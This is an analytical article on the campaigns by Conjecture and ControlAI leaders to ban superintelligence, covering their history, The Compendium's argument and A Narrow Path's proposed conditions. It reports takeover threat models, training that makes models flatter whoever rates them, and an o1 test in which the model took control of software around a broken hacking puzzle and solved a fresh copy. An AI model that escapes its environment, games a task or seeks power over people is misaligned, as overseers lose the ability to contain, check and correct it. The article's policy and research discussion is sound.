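# The Campaigns by Conjecture and ControlAI Leaders to Prohibit Superintelligence

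## The people, the organisations and what they asked for from 2023

Since 2023 a few people around Conjecture, an AI company in London, and ControlAI, a non-profit advocacy group, have campaigned for governments to forbid the development of superintelligent AI. They believe such an AI would probably cause human extinction, because nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than its makers. They also believe the companies racing to build it will not stop unless the law makes them. In October 2024 they published *The Compendium*, which makes this case, and *A Narrow Path*, which sets out a policy plan. Since then they have mostly lobbied, and ControlAI's staff have briefed legislators in the UK, the United States, Canada and Germany. In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in the British Parliament to ban superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative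 Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress, though both are unlikely to pass.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can do at a computer. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI that exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual tasks. These are working definitions, and the campaigners and their allies do not all use them. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, describes a system "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", which measures power more than skill. The American bill sets a lower bar. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, the word "match" extends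 the ban to AGI. They also include any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The phrase became common in 2023. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), OpenAI, Meta and regulators used it that year to separate the largest and potentially riskiest models from the rest. A trained model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights or parameters. A model has open weights if its developer publishes these numbers. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

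The proposals use two similar-looking units for different purposes. FLOP counts arithmetic operations and measures the total computation used to train a model, while FLOP/s counts operations per second and measures the speed of the hardware. A data centre running at 10^20 FLOP/s takes about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 FLOP, and one running at a hundredth of that speed takes more than three years. A legal cap on FLOP limits the total computation used to train any one model, however long the training takes. A cap on FLOP/s limits the speed of the hardware, so a developer who broke the rules would take longer to finish a forbidden model, and others would have more time to notice.

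### Who founded what

EleutherAI, the oldest of the organisations, was started in July 2020 by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao. It was a volunteer research group that met on the chat service Discord to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI made available only through its own service. The group had nothing to do with bans. Leahy had tried something similar alone as a student in 2019, when he built a setup in his dormitory room to train a model like GPT-2 while OpenAI was withholding the full version. EleutherAI published a large training dataset, The Pile, in December 2020, and then a series of models. The last from Leahy's time there was the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B, in February 2022. Leahy has since changed his mind about releasing powerful models openly. EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in early 2023, under Stella Biderman, Curtis Huebner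 and Shivanshu Purohit.

Leahy and Black then founded Conjecture with Gabriel Alfour. Accounts of when they founded it range from late 2021 to March 2022, and the company announced itself on 8 April 2022. It was a for-profit start-up for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Conjecture (2022) listed Nat Friedman, Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried among its investors, and explained that selling products would let the company raise money quickly while the founders kept complete control. The announcement made no policy demands, but it stated two beliefs on which the later campaigns rest: that AGI was probably not far off, and that developers would probably reach it with existing machine-learning methods, largely by making models bigger. Adam Shimi, until then an independent researcher, was to manage a programme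 for outside researchers working on the conceptual side of alignment.

ControlAI came next. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* dates the group's formation to October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Press coverage that month credited Leahy. Best of AI's *Sunak’s global AI safety summit risks achieving very little, warns tech boss* (2023), a summary of a Guardian report of 20 October, describes him as the head of Conjecture who "has launched a campaign called Control AI". ControlAI's *About Us*, however, names Andrea Miotti as founder and chief executive. Miotti worked at both organisations at the time, which helps reconcile the two accounts. A policy paper he published that month gives his affiliation as "Control AI & Conjecture", and Wikipedia's *Draft:ControlAI*, an article still awaiting acceptance,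 describes him as Conjecture's former head of strategy and governance. ControlAI most likely grew out of Conjecture's policy work, with Miotti in charge and Leahy, who was much better known, as its public voice.

There is no sign that Miotti had any part in EleutherAI. He is not on the list of its founders, and his official biography, ControlAI's *Andrea Miotti*, does not mention it. That omission alone proves little, since the biography also leaves out Conjecture.

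Only some of the founders of EleutherAI and Conjecture became campaigners. Leahy and Alfour wrote *The Compendium* with Miotti, Shimi and Chris Scammell, who had also worked at Conjecture. Alfour testified beside Leahy to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in December 2025, and Shimi became a policy researcher at ControlAI. Black and Gao did not co-write *The Compendium* and are not on ControlAI's published staff list. Nothing in the record connects them with the demand for a ban, so it is a mistake to attribute that demand to "the founders of EleutherAI".

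In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had previously advised, as its US director. Miotti has since confirmed that Leahy lives in Washington and leads the American work. ControlAI is a company limited by guarantee in the UK, a common form for British non-profits, and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a tax status that leaves it free to lobby. Germany requires anyone lobbying the federal parliament to register, and the Bundestag lobby register lists donations as ControlAI's main source of money and Miotti as its only named lobbyist.

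### From a pause to compute caps

The first demand came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. In March 2023 Leahy signed its open letter, which called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed the statement, which was possible because it asked for no particular policy. The laboratories did not pause. In September Anthony Aguirre, who had organised the March letter, told Axios that the coming British summit was now the best chance of slowing AI development.

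ControlAI's first campaign had the narrow aim of keeping governments from endorsing responsible scaling policies (RSPs) at the Bletchley summit. Several laboratories had begun to adopt these policies, which were voluntary commitments to add safeguards, or to stop, when their models reached stated levels of danger. ControlAI saw them as a licence to keep scaling, but others who shared its fears thought it was attacking the wrong thing. Afterwards ControlAI claimed that it had put AI on British front pages, that the prime minister had declined to use the term "responsible scaling" even when asked directly, and that the summit's communiqué had not endorsed scaling. The communiqué's text confirms the last claim, but it is much harder to know how far a group a few weeks old was responsible, and a list of achievements on the group's own website is not enough evidence to tell.

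*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), a paper from that October, shows more clearly what ControlAI wanted in place of RSPs. Miotti and Akash Wasil, who was then also at ControlAI, called voluntary commitments from companies an inappropriate and insufficient response to the risk of extinction. They proposed, among other things, a global cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), an international body that would put advanced AI under democratic oversight rather than stop everyone from building it.

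Still, the idea of an outright ban was already circulating. The Guardian reported on 20 October that Leahy wanted a complete moratorium on developing AGI. ControlAI had also commissioned YouGov to poll the British public. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), a bulletin from an allied group, reported that 74 per cent thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities and 60 per cent supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. An advocacy group chose those questions, and few respondents can have spent long on the subject. But the poll shows that ControlAI began testing the word "ban" on the public in the month it was formed.

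The next two campaigns asked for ordinary regulation, and neither asked any laboratory to halt its research. Late in 2023 the European Union was finishing its AI Act, and France, Germany and Italy wanted to let developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products are built) regulate themselves. ControlAI campaigned to keep binding rules for these models in the Act. It then pressed for laws against deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that imitate real people. Leahy connected deepfakes with extinction in an interview with TIME, which ran under a headline to the effect that stopping AI from killing us begins with regulating deepfakes. On this view, a law against a harm that voters could already see would be a first exercise in holding developers to account.

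### From regulation to prohibition

*A Narrow Path* made prohibition the central demand in October 2024, with a plan to keep superintelligence from being built for twenty years. The lobbying that followed did not at first ask for a ban. ControlAI says it began briefing legislators in November 2024. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the statement it asked British parliamentarians to sign recognises the risk of extinction from AI, identifies superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A parliamentarian could agree with all of that and still oppose a ban, so the 125 signatures that ControlAI had collected after sixteen months show support for regulation but are weaker evidence of support for prohibition.

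The public language became stronger in October 2025, when Miotti published "We Need a Global Movement to Prohibit Superintelligent AI" in TIME. That month a much wider group, including Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reproduced the text. By 2026 ControlAI's own request had also become stronger, and its British site now invites citizens to ask their MPs for legislation prohibiting the development of superintelligence.

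The British and American bills both came in September. ControlAI wrote the British one with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic ban as the first step towards an international agreement. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) said the bill was due to be introduced on 8 September and that such bills, which individual members bring without government support, mostly serve to raise awareness. Sanders and Casar announced the American bill on 3 September and unveiled it on the 23rd. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that it would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

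Set side by side, the demands differ in what they would stop and for how long.

| Date | Demand | What would stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter that Leahy signed | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| October 2023 | Leahy in the Guardian | Development of AGI | A moratorium with no stated end |
| October 2023 | Miotti and Wasil | Training runs above a global compute cap | As long as the cap stands |
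| October 2024 | *A Narrow Path* | Development of superintelligence | Twenty years |
| From November 2024 | Statement for UK legislators | Nothing outright; binding regulation of the most powerful systems | Not applicable |
| September 2026 | Sobel's bill, drafted by ControlAI | Development, deployment and operation of superintelligence | Open-ended |
| September 2026 | Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence; also advanced AI development | Permanently; until safety rules exist |

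ControlAI's requests to legislators have broadly moved from regulation to prohibition, but its leaders' own aims changed less, since Leahy was already calling for a complete stop in 2023. The scope of the proposed bans has also narrowed. The March 2023 letter would have frozen AI at the level of GPT-4, which developers passed long ago, and the moratorium proposed that October covered AGI. The present demand covers superintelligence and would leave alone most of the AI that people now use. ControlAI declines to support moratoriums on data centres, a popular cause in American local politics, because they do not address the risk of extinction. It still supports regulation, including a bipartisan American bill that would let regulators throttle, suspend or shut down a dangerous system, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* from Rep. Lieu's House office.

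The campaigners leave open whether the ban should ever end. Miotti has written that ControlAI is unsure whether humanity should one day look for a way to build superintelligence safely, under adequate institutions and by a just process. He thinks a globally enforced ban would have to come first in either case.

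## The argument of The Compendium for stopping the race to superintelligence

By October 2024, the case for stopping had already been made, but it was scattered across blog posts and interviews, most of them meant for people who already knew the field. In Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, a podcast interview from that November, Leahy said he had started *The Compendium* to put the whole argument in one place, in words that a reader with no technical background could follow. He said that policymakers in Washington kept meeting people who warned that AI might kill everyone but advised against banning it. Leahy thought these people belonged to two camps, and he also wanted *The Compendium* to "drive a wedge" between them. One camp would accept AGI if the right company built it, and the other would not accept it from any company. He did not think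 they could coordinate with anyone until they noticed that they disagreed.

*The Compendium*, by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, opens by summarizing its argument in order. The argument reduces to six premises and a conclusion.

1. AI progress now comes mainly from more resources (chips, data, money, electricity) and much less from new ideas.
2. Nobody has a theory of intelligence that would put a ceiling on this progress. The only guide is the observed trend, which is steep.
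3. An AI that can do every task a person can do at a computer can also do AI research. AGI would therefore lead quickly to superintelligence, and then to systems that the authors call godlike.
4. Humans could not control such systems, which would reshape the world with no regard for people and destroy them in the process.
5. Preventing this takes scientific breakthroughs that will probably not come in time.
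6. Present work on AI safety and governance will not close the gap, partly because the companies in the race have captured much of it.

*The Compendium* concludes that humanity must oppose the race to AGI and build global institutions mature enough to decide how to develop the technology.

### Why the authors expect AGI

Leahy describes AI as "grown, not written". People write an ordinary program line by line, but a training procedure sets the numbers that make up a language model. The numbers start out random. A computer feeds the model a passage with the next word hidden, and the model produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary. If it gives the right word a probability of 0.10, the training procedure turns this into an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability, which is about 2.30. The procedure then works out, for each number in the model, whether a slightly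 higher or lower value would have made the error smaller, and moves the number a little in that direction. The right word might now get a probability of 0.11, for an error of about 2.21. After an enormous number of these steps on different text, the model predicts well and has acquired grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Nobody wrote rules for these, and nobody can find them simply by looking at the finished numbers.

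Leahy compares a neural network with the Oracle database, which a former engineer described on a web forum as 20 million lines of code with thousands of interacting settings. Changing a few lines meant running millions of tests for days and then fixing the thousands that failed. Such complexity eventually stops a normal program from growing. He argues that a neural network's bugs are even harder to find and that it has no separate functions that engineers could test one by one. Yet its makers can keep improving it by adding data and chips. They evaluate the finished model, but an evaluation only samples its behaviour.

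The first premise is that resources drive progress and that progress does not require understanding. The Compendium supports this mainly with the growth of computation and spending over the preceding decade, though its first version had some of the figures wrong. It compared the $43,000 cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 with a cost of $20 in 2024, a fall of more than two thousandfold. A reader pointed out that the two costs were for models of different sizes. For the same size, the 2024 cost was about $250, a fall of about 170-fold, and Leahy and colleagues corrected the passage. The first version also named electricity as the most likely obstacle to further growth, but put the electricity use of a modern training data centre at no more than that of 1,000 American households. The same discussion produced a figure of about 121,000 households for a cluster of 100,000 chips, and Leahy and colleagues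 promised to check. Neither mistake damages the premise much. The fall in GPT-2's training cost is more of a problem for it, because part of the fall came from better training methods, which are ideas rather than resources.

The second premise is that nobody knows of a limit that AI could not pass. Knowing of one would make the added resources less alarming. Leahy suggests that a real science of intelligence would contain theorems of the form "to drive a car, a system must be at least this intelligent", and the closest thing he could name was a result about sorting. A program that sorts a list of n items by comparing two at a time must distinguish between n! possible starting orders, and each comparison can at best halve the number still possible. The program therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, or about 8,530 for a list of 1,000 items. Nobody has a theorem like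 this for driving or for running a company. The scaling laws that AI companies use, which Leahy calls alchemy, predict a model's average error from the resources that go into it, but they do not predict which abilities a model with that error will have.

This is an inference from ignorance, and alone it proves very little, because the lack of a theory is no more a reason to think that AI will pass human ability than to think that it will not. The positive case has to rest on the trend, and The Compendium does have evidence for that, since AI systems had been overtaking people on one benchmark after another. Leahy argues further that the trend will not stop short of anything important. He thinks that intelligence consists of many small information-processing tasks, that AI is improving at all of them, and that words like "agency" name no further ingredient that machines might lack. He also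 warns that exponential growth misleads people about how far there is left to go. Something that has taken a century to reach 3, and doubles every two years, passes 90 ten years later. The arithmetic is correct, but he offered it as a hypothetical and did not say what quantity in AI is doubling.

### From AGI to a system that nobody controls

AI research is work that people do at computers, so an AI that can do all such work can, by definition, do AI research. Leahy then lists the advantages such a system would have over a human researcher. Its owner could copy it onto millions of chips, every copy would run faster than a person and never tire, and anything one copy learned could go to all the others at once. He expects superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than all of humanity together, within about six months of AGI. *The Compendium* similarly estimates that, at a later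 stage, a system about as smart as humanity could pass every human scientific frontier in weeks or months. These are inferences that nobody has tested.

They also fit badly with the first premise. If a shortage of chips and power holds AI back, a million tireless researchers would supply something that is not scarce. Leahy gave an answer to this while talking about something else. He is fairly sure that some undiscovered algorithms are ten, a hundred or even a million times as efficient as current ones, and he knows of no law that rules out human-level AI on a laptop. On this view, resources have brought AI most of the way, and ideas from the machines would take it the rest of the way. That is consistent, but the six months then depend on a guess about algorithms that nobody has found.

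The Compendium relies mostly on analogy to argue that humans could not control a superintelligence. Humans have driven a great many other species to extinction, seldom out of malice, and the animals could do nothing about it. Humans would be in the same position relative to a superintelligence. The Compendium also draws an analogy with chess. Its first version gave an average player, rated 1200, odds of one in a million against a grandmaster rated 2500, and essentially no chance against the best program, rated 3600. The standard rating formula gives the weaker player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), where D is the difference in rating. That is about 1 in 1,800 against the grandmaster and one in a million against the program. The error does not affect the point that a big enough gap in skill leaves the weaker side with no practical chance. But skill alone decides a chess game, and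 the analogy cannot show that the same is true of the world.

Leahy says that if the American government had a single mind, cleverer than anyone alive, and was out to get you, you would have no defence. Even the actual government does cruel and stupid things that nobody in it wanted, because the system has bugs, and he expects an artificial superintelligence to do harm in the same way. He does not think people would see a war coming. Markets would behave oddly, new technology would appear with no clear origin, and people would still be arguing about what was happening when it was too late to act. This scenario is speculation, but it explains why he puts no faith in waiting for a warning.

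Several readers complained that *The Compendium* never gives a detailed argument from godlike AI to extinction. Leahy and colleagues replied that they had heard this from a number of people, far more often from very technical readers than from others, and that they were working on it. In later statements they put more weight on control. The description of Machine Learning Street Talk's March 2025 interview with Leahy and Alfour, also titled *The Compendium*, frames the danger as "intelligence domination", in which an advanced AI subordinates humanity much as humans dominate less intelligent species. On the front page of the document's website, as of March 2026, Leahy and colleagues wrote that AIs outsmarting humanity would mean "game over" because "no one knows how to keep control of these AIs". That claim about control is easier to defend than a prediction of what an uncontrolled superintelligence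 would do.

### Why they do not expect a solution in time

The Compendium includes the preferences and ethical principles of whole groups in its definition of alignment. Leahy says that once a superintelligence exists, everything that happens in the world happens through it, so human wishes affect the future only if they get through it too. Alignment in this sense is a huge problem. People would have to work out what they want, reconcile the wants of different religions and countries, and foresee the consequences of acting on those wants, which according to The Compendium would take better science in every technical field. They would also need processes for keeping all of this on course. The Compendium argues that understanding every neuron in a model would not be enough, just as a complete neuroscience would not explain how a company works. The summary cites a need for "Nobel-prize-level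 breakthroughs" and a cost of billions or trillions of dollars.

Leahy does not count the yearly improvement in chatbots' behavior as progress toward controlling superintelligence. As he describes it, developers punish a model until it stops doing what they dislike, and they learn little about why it did it. Feedback can also teach a system to please whoever gives it, much as a dog that has already had breakfast from one member of the household will still beg the next one for food. He compares current methods to building longer and longer ladders to reach the moon. He also argues that a level of reliability that is fine in a chatbot is not fine in a system with the powers of a government. Although the argument is made by analogy, it is sound engineering to tolerate fewer failures when each one would do more harm.

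He concedes that alignment could in principle proceed by trial and error. Developers would build a slightly stronger model, stop until they understood every part of it, and then build the next. He says they instead take the largest step they think they can get away with, as often as possible, like someone trying to learn to make explosives safely by mixing chemicals as fast as they can.

Many researchers hope that AI will do the alignment research. The Compendium argues that humans would still have to check the results, which it likens to preschoolers reviewing "the work of a million Einsteins". One reader thought it more likely that the checking would resemble smart scientists reviewing somewhat smarter ones, while able to see all their work in progress. Which comparison is right depends largely on how fast AI improves after it reaches human level, so the fifth premise relies on the third.

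The argument also depends on timing. In November 2024 Leahy put the deadline "in the next couple of years". Two years later nobody has built a superintelligence, but the argument requires only that someone will build one before anyone knows how to control it. In its summary, The Compendium claims only to "suspect" that there is not enough time.

### Who drives the race

Leahy thinks money alone cannot explain the race, because until recently AGI was a poor investment. He sorts the people in it into five overlapping groups. The "utopists" believe they can use AGI to bring about a wonderful future if they build it first. He puts Anthropic in this group, along with many people at OpenAI and much of effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible. The big technology companies want power. Accelerationists hold that new technology is always good, and opportunists go wherever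 there is money, as they did earlier with blockchain. The smallest group, the "zealots", would welcome AI replacing humanity. Leahy's example is the story that Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a speciesist for objecting to this.

In Leahy's account, the utopists began the race with small companies, and technology giants then took over funding it, with Google backing DeepMind, Microsoft backing OpenAI and Amazon backing Anthropic. Leahy finds the giants more ruthless but also more predictable, and would prefer them in charge if AGI were far off. He says governments come next, and describes an "entente" strategy of persuading the United States to reach AGI before China does, which he attributes to Anthropic, the funder Open Philanthropy and parts of the RAND Corporation. He accuses the strategy's supporters of lying to the government, but in the interview he offers no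 evidence that they don't believe what they say, and his own description of utopists suggests that they would believe it.

Supporters of racing say that if America stops, China will continue. Leahy answers that this is not a prisoner's dilemma, the textbook game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does. He argues that if China builds an uncontrolled AGI, everyone dies, and if America races too, everyone dies a little sooner. This is correct if a hurried AGI is nearly certain to escape control, but it won't persuade people who doubt that. Let p be the chance that the winner can control what it has built. The most a country can gain by racing is p times the value of winning rather than letting its rival win. If p is close to zero, the gain disappears, as Leahy says. If p is one half, a government that dreads its rival's victory may prefer to race despite the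 danger.

The sixth premise, that the companies have captured much of the work on safety, rests partly on documented facts and partly on inferences about motive. Leahy compares the laboratories to tobacco companies that called for more research on lung cancer to delay regulation. His main example is a Senate hearing at which Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a 2015 warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about humanity's survival. Blumenthal assumed the warning was about jobs, and according to Leahy, Altman let him think so. Leahy also argues that someone who feared AGI enough to refuse to build it would not stay at a company building it, so the calm of those who stay is weak evidence of safety, just as an oil executive's calm is weak evidence that the climate is safe.

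Some of the written evidence is weaker. The Compendium quotes Anthropic as saying it generally does not publish certain work, to avoid speeding up AI capabilities, and treats the release of Claude as a breach of this policy. A reader supplied the rest of the passage, in which Anthropic says it held back the first Claude in 2022 and began to deploy it once the gap to other public models had narrowed. Leahy says he can make such criticisms because he does not depend on anyone for money. At the time, he ran an AI company with outside investors, though its founders had kept control.

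The Compendium also makes a more general criticism of AI governance, which does not depend on anyone's motives. It calls the prevailing approach, including the companies' responsible scaling policies, a "reactive framework" because development continues until somebody detects a danger. Other high-risk industries have to show that a product is safe before proceeding. The Compendium adds that a warning would probably not settle anything, since people tend to dispute each threshold just as AI reaches it.

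### Which premises carry the conclusion

Much of this argument could be wrong without undermining its conclusion. If AI progress depends more on ideas than on chips, the danger might come later or from an unexpected developer, but an uncontrollable system would be no safer. The proposed remedy would be weaker, though, because limits on hardware work only while dangerous systems need a lot of it. If going from AGI to superintelligence took ten years rather than six months, people could study AGI before the last step. That would weaken the case for stopping at AGI but leave the case for stopping short of superintelligence mostly intact. The motives of the people in the race matter even less, because even if all safety researchers were sincere and independent, their work would still have to succeed.

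The argument does not even depend on extinction. Leahy says that an uncontrolled superintelligence would end human influence over the future whether people died at once or survived like chimpanzees in a zoo. Someone who expects people to survive in that state has nearly as much reason to want the race stopped as someone who expects extinction.

The argument requires three claims: superintelligence is possible, people could not control one by default, and nobody will learn how to control one before somebody builds it. The first is the easiest to grant. The argument depends most on the other two, which The Compendium supports mainly with analogies and the general difficulty of the problem. If either of these is false, the right policy may be great care rather than a halt.

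The six premises also leave a gap in the argument, because all of them could be true and the race might still be unstoppable. Leahy and colleagues address this only by saying that they are far from achieving the governance they want "but believe it to be possible".

Leahy also makes a moral argument that does not depend on any of the six. He thinks that even if a company could build AGI safely, it would have no right to impose that future on everybody else. He believes humanity should decide democratically, though he declined to say in the interview what it should decide. This argument supports public control of AGI more than it supports a ban, and people who find the talk of extinction far-fetched could accept it.

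### What the authors ask of readers, and how A Narrow Path differs

Leahy asks little of most readers. He advises them not to give up their jobs or make AI risk their identity, because they would burn out, and suggests spending an hour or two a week on it instead. They might write down what future they want, what stands in the way and whom they could ask for help. They might also talk to friends or write politely to their representatives. He knows of a man who got three meetings by sending his local politicians a weekly summary of AI news. In his experience, many powerful people have never heard the arguments for extinction risk explained, let alone rejected them. He asks more of the people who run the AI laboratories. If they feel trapped in a race, he says, they should go to the president, the United Nations and the newspapers and ask for help in stopping everyone at once.

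On the forum LessWrong, a reader called Akash objected that The Compendium describes the most important problem in the world, says that nearly everyone else is approaching it wrongly, and then tells people to post on Twitter and talk to their friends. Akash asked why anyone would leave a good job for that. One co-author replied that the team had cut a closing section on how such actions add up to preventing extinction, because they could not get it clear before their deadline. They had written mainly for people with little background, and expected those with more to get in touch. The co-author thought the second version should propose bigger projects. The same co-author advised people considering government jobs to be frank about the risks, even where this is unwelcome, and patient with officials, many of whom care but do not know what is going on.

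In the same reply, Leahy and colleagues explained how *The Compendium* relates to *A Narrow Path*. They described two good ways to make strategy. One is to begin with a complete plan and ask whether it would keep people safe from superintelligence if governments carried out every part of it. *A Narrow Path* does this, working backwards from what it would take to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The other, which *The Compendium* follows, is to look for things that any good plan will need and work on those straight away. They regard public understanding as a bottleneck because they cannot picture a world that avoids the danger while most people have never heard of it. They do not claim that talking to friends and legislators adds up to the measures in *A Narrow Path*. The reply also doesn't say that all five support that plan, only that "a number of the authors" do. They also tested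 responsible scaling policies for completeness by asking what happens after a company detects a dangerous capability, and thought that almost any adequate answer would require intervention on the scale of *A Narrow Path*.

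## A Narrow Path: a plan to prevent superintelligence for twenty years

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. The plan starts from the premise that superintelligence threatens human extinction, and sets out what governments would have to do to stop anyone from building it for at least twenty years and to leave the world stable afterwards. ControlAI wanted countries to agree on the solution, because one that a single power forced on the rest would bring dangers of its own. ControlAI staff said they had looked for another plan that tried to solve the whole problem and had not found one.

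The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries pass laws and create regulators to prevent superintelligence at home. In Phase 1, Stability, they build international institutions so that neither a rogue developer nor rivalry between states undoes those laws. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists learn to build "transformative" AI, which would be powerful enough to change the economy but remain a tool under human control.

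Miotti explained the twenty-year figure that month in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. The plan assumes that superintelligence could arrive in three to fifteen years. The low end follows a recent estimate by Sam Altman, and the high end allows for the possibility that building bigger models stops working but algorithms keep improving. Miotti called the twenty-year figure a forcing function because it made the drafters test the whole plan against a deadline instead of settling for measures that help only a little. He also thinks governments need most of the twenty years to build institutions and fund the science, since large projects usually take longer than expected.

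Neither reason shows that researchers would learn to control a superintelligence within twenty years, and Miotti knows people who think the period is too short. Twenty years makes most sense as the minimum time for which the measures should be able to prevent superintelligence. Others have since chosen dates for other reasons. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers think people can slow the technology until the world is ready but cannot prevent it permanently.

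Because the question assumes the danger, the plan's introduction has to make the case for it. A reader on the forum LessWrong checked the sourcing of four factual claims in the introduction and passed two. The claim that people can create AI to rival humanity rested on a March 2023 magazine article whose author had given ChatGPT an IQ test and scored it at 155. The reader thought the claim was probably true but that the article didn't establish it. Another claim relied on "reasonable" estimates, apparently of what such a system would cost, without citing a source.

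The reader accepted the claim that AI companies call superintelligence a matter of "when" and not "if". A second reader disagreed, with good reason, because one of the two sources was an essay that an Anthropic employee had written in a personal capacity, and both discuss what "could" happen. The best-supported claim was that leading scientists, company heads and politicians had acknowledged the risk, but one footnote cited a report from the firm Gladstone AI, which falls well short of showing that the US government agrees. The first reader judged about half of the claims accurate and guessed that this was normal for advocacy. The inaccuracies don't affect the merits of the policies, which depend on whether they would work, but they matter to a legislator who first encounters the argument in A Narrow Path.

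### Four conditions for safety

Phase 0 depends on four conditions that governments would enforce by law. One directly prohibits AI from reaching a superhuman level at general tasks. This would block the most obvious route to superintelligence, which is to keep making general systems more capable. A single system that outperformed people at science, persuasion and planning would be illegal, but AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, would remain legal because it far outperforms people at only one task.

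Nobody can measure general intelligence directly, so ControlAI uses computation as a proxy and would require licences for large training runs. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that computation is the best proxy available but that developers can get round it. The "Chinchilla" rules, which balance the size of a model against the amount of text it is trained on, gave much better results from the same computation. OpenAI's o1, then its newest model, used much of its computation while answering questions, which a limit on training does not cover. Under the plan, regulators would therefore also treat an AI that outperforms remote workers at their jobs as though it had crossed a compute threshold, however little computation went into it.

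This test is hard to reconcile with Miotti's assurance that a society without superintelligence would still automate the vast majority of its labour. Many narrow tools together might automate that much, but a general system that could do it alone would outperform remote workers and so trigger the test.

The ban on "unbounded" AIs is meant to stop developers from building something far more capable than they intended and finding out only afterwards. ControlAI calls an AI bounded if its developer can say beforehand what it will and will not be able to do, about as confidently as an engineer can calculate from a blueprint how many cars a bridge will carry. A model whose abilities its developer discovers only after training is therefore unbounded. A network trained only on medical images that can only report signs of cancer is bounded, since it has no means of writing or running code. Miotti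 thinks a general system could also be bounded if, for instance, its developer left all chemistry out of the training data and showed that the model had not worked any out from the rest.

By his own account, that is how developers make large language models, and they are still finding new abilities a year after release. Read strictly, the condition therefore stops all such models until the science advances enough for developers to meet it. Miotti's looser version requires proof only about particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Even that proof could be hard to supply, since Miotti and Wasil had conceded a year earlier that experts did not know how to demonstrate that a model is safe.

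A third condition forbids AIs that can break out of their environment, because limits on a system do little if it can leave the place where they apply. Miotti's example came from OpenAI's own tests of o1 in September 2024. The testers gave the model a hacking puzzle inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps programs away from the real one. The puzzle was broken, but the model gained control of the software around it, started a fresh copy of the puzzle and solved it there. The model never left the server, and people still disagree about whether this counts as an escape. Under the plan, outside inspectors would settle such disputes, and the developer would have to remove the ability, contain it or give up the model.

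A model's ability to escape depends on its surroundings as well as its skill, so the same model might meet this condition on one company's servers and violate it on another's. The interviewer suggested that companies already had every reason to prevent escapes. Miotti replied that they also had every reason to avoid extinction, and that giving a system freer access makes it more useful in the short term.

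The remaining condition, "no AIs improving AIs", is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, the runaway improvement that *The Compendium* predicts once AIs can do AI research. The clearest violation would be using GPT-4 to help considerably in developing GPT-5. A programmer at an AI company could still let GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, correct typing errors or write trivial functions, and could use AI to transcribe a meeting about a new model. Nvidia could also keep using AI to design chips. Better chips speed up AI too, but they are physical objects that a regulator can count, unlike better algorithms.

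A Narrow Path would have national regulators enforce its rules with some independence from politicians. They could halt a training run, permanently revoke a licence, prosecute individuals and, in the extreme case, dissolve a company and auction its assets. Cloud providers would have to know who their customers were and be able to shut a model down. One reader asked why ControlAI would leave shutdowns to firms that lose money from them. The reader wanted regulators to have that power, with companies free to sue for damages if it was used needlessly, but then noticed that the plan seems to intend this eventually, through controls built into the chips.

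### The dispute over AIs that improve AIs

Cody Rushing's *Note 1* (2024), a short critique from the week the plan appeared, objected to one of the plan's four conditions. Rushing found the bans on unbounded and escaping AIs reasonable, and thought the limit on general intelligence might be, but thought the ban on AIs improving AIs should probably be dropped. Rushing argued that this ban adds protection in only two cases. The first is an accidental explosion of capabilities, whose likelihood is controversial. The second is a malicious group using AI to build a dangerous model faster, which other measures would address better.

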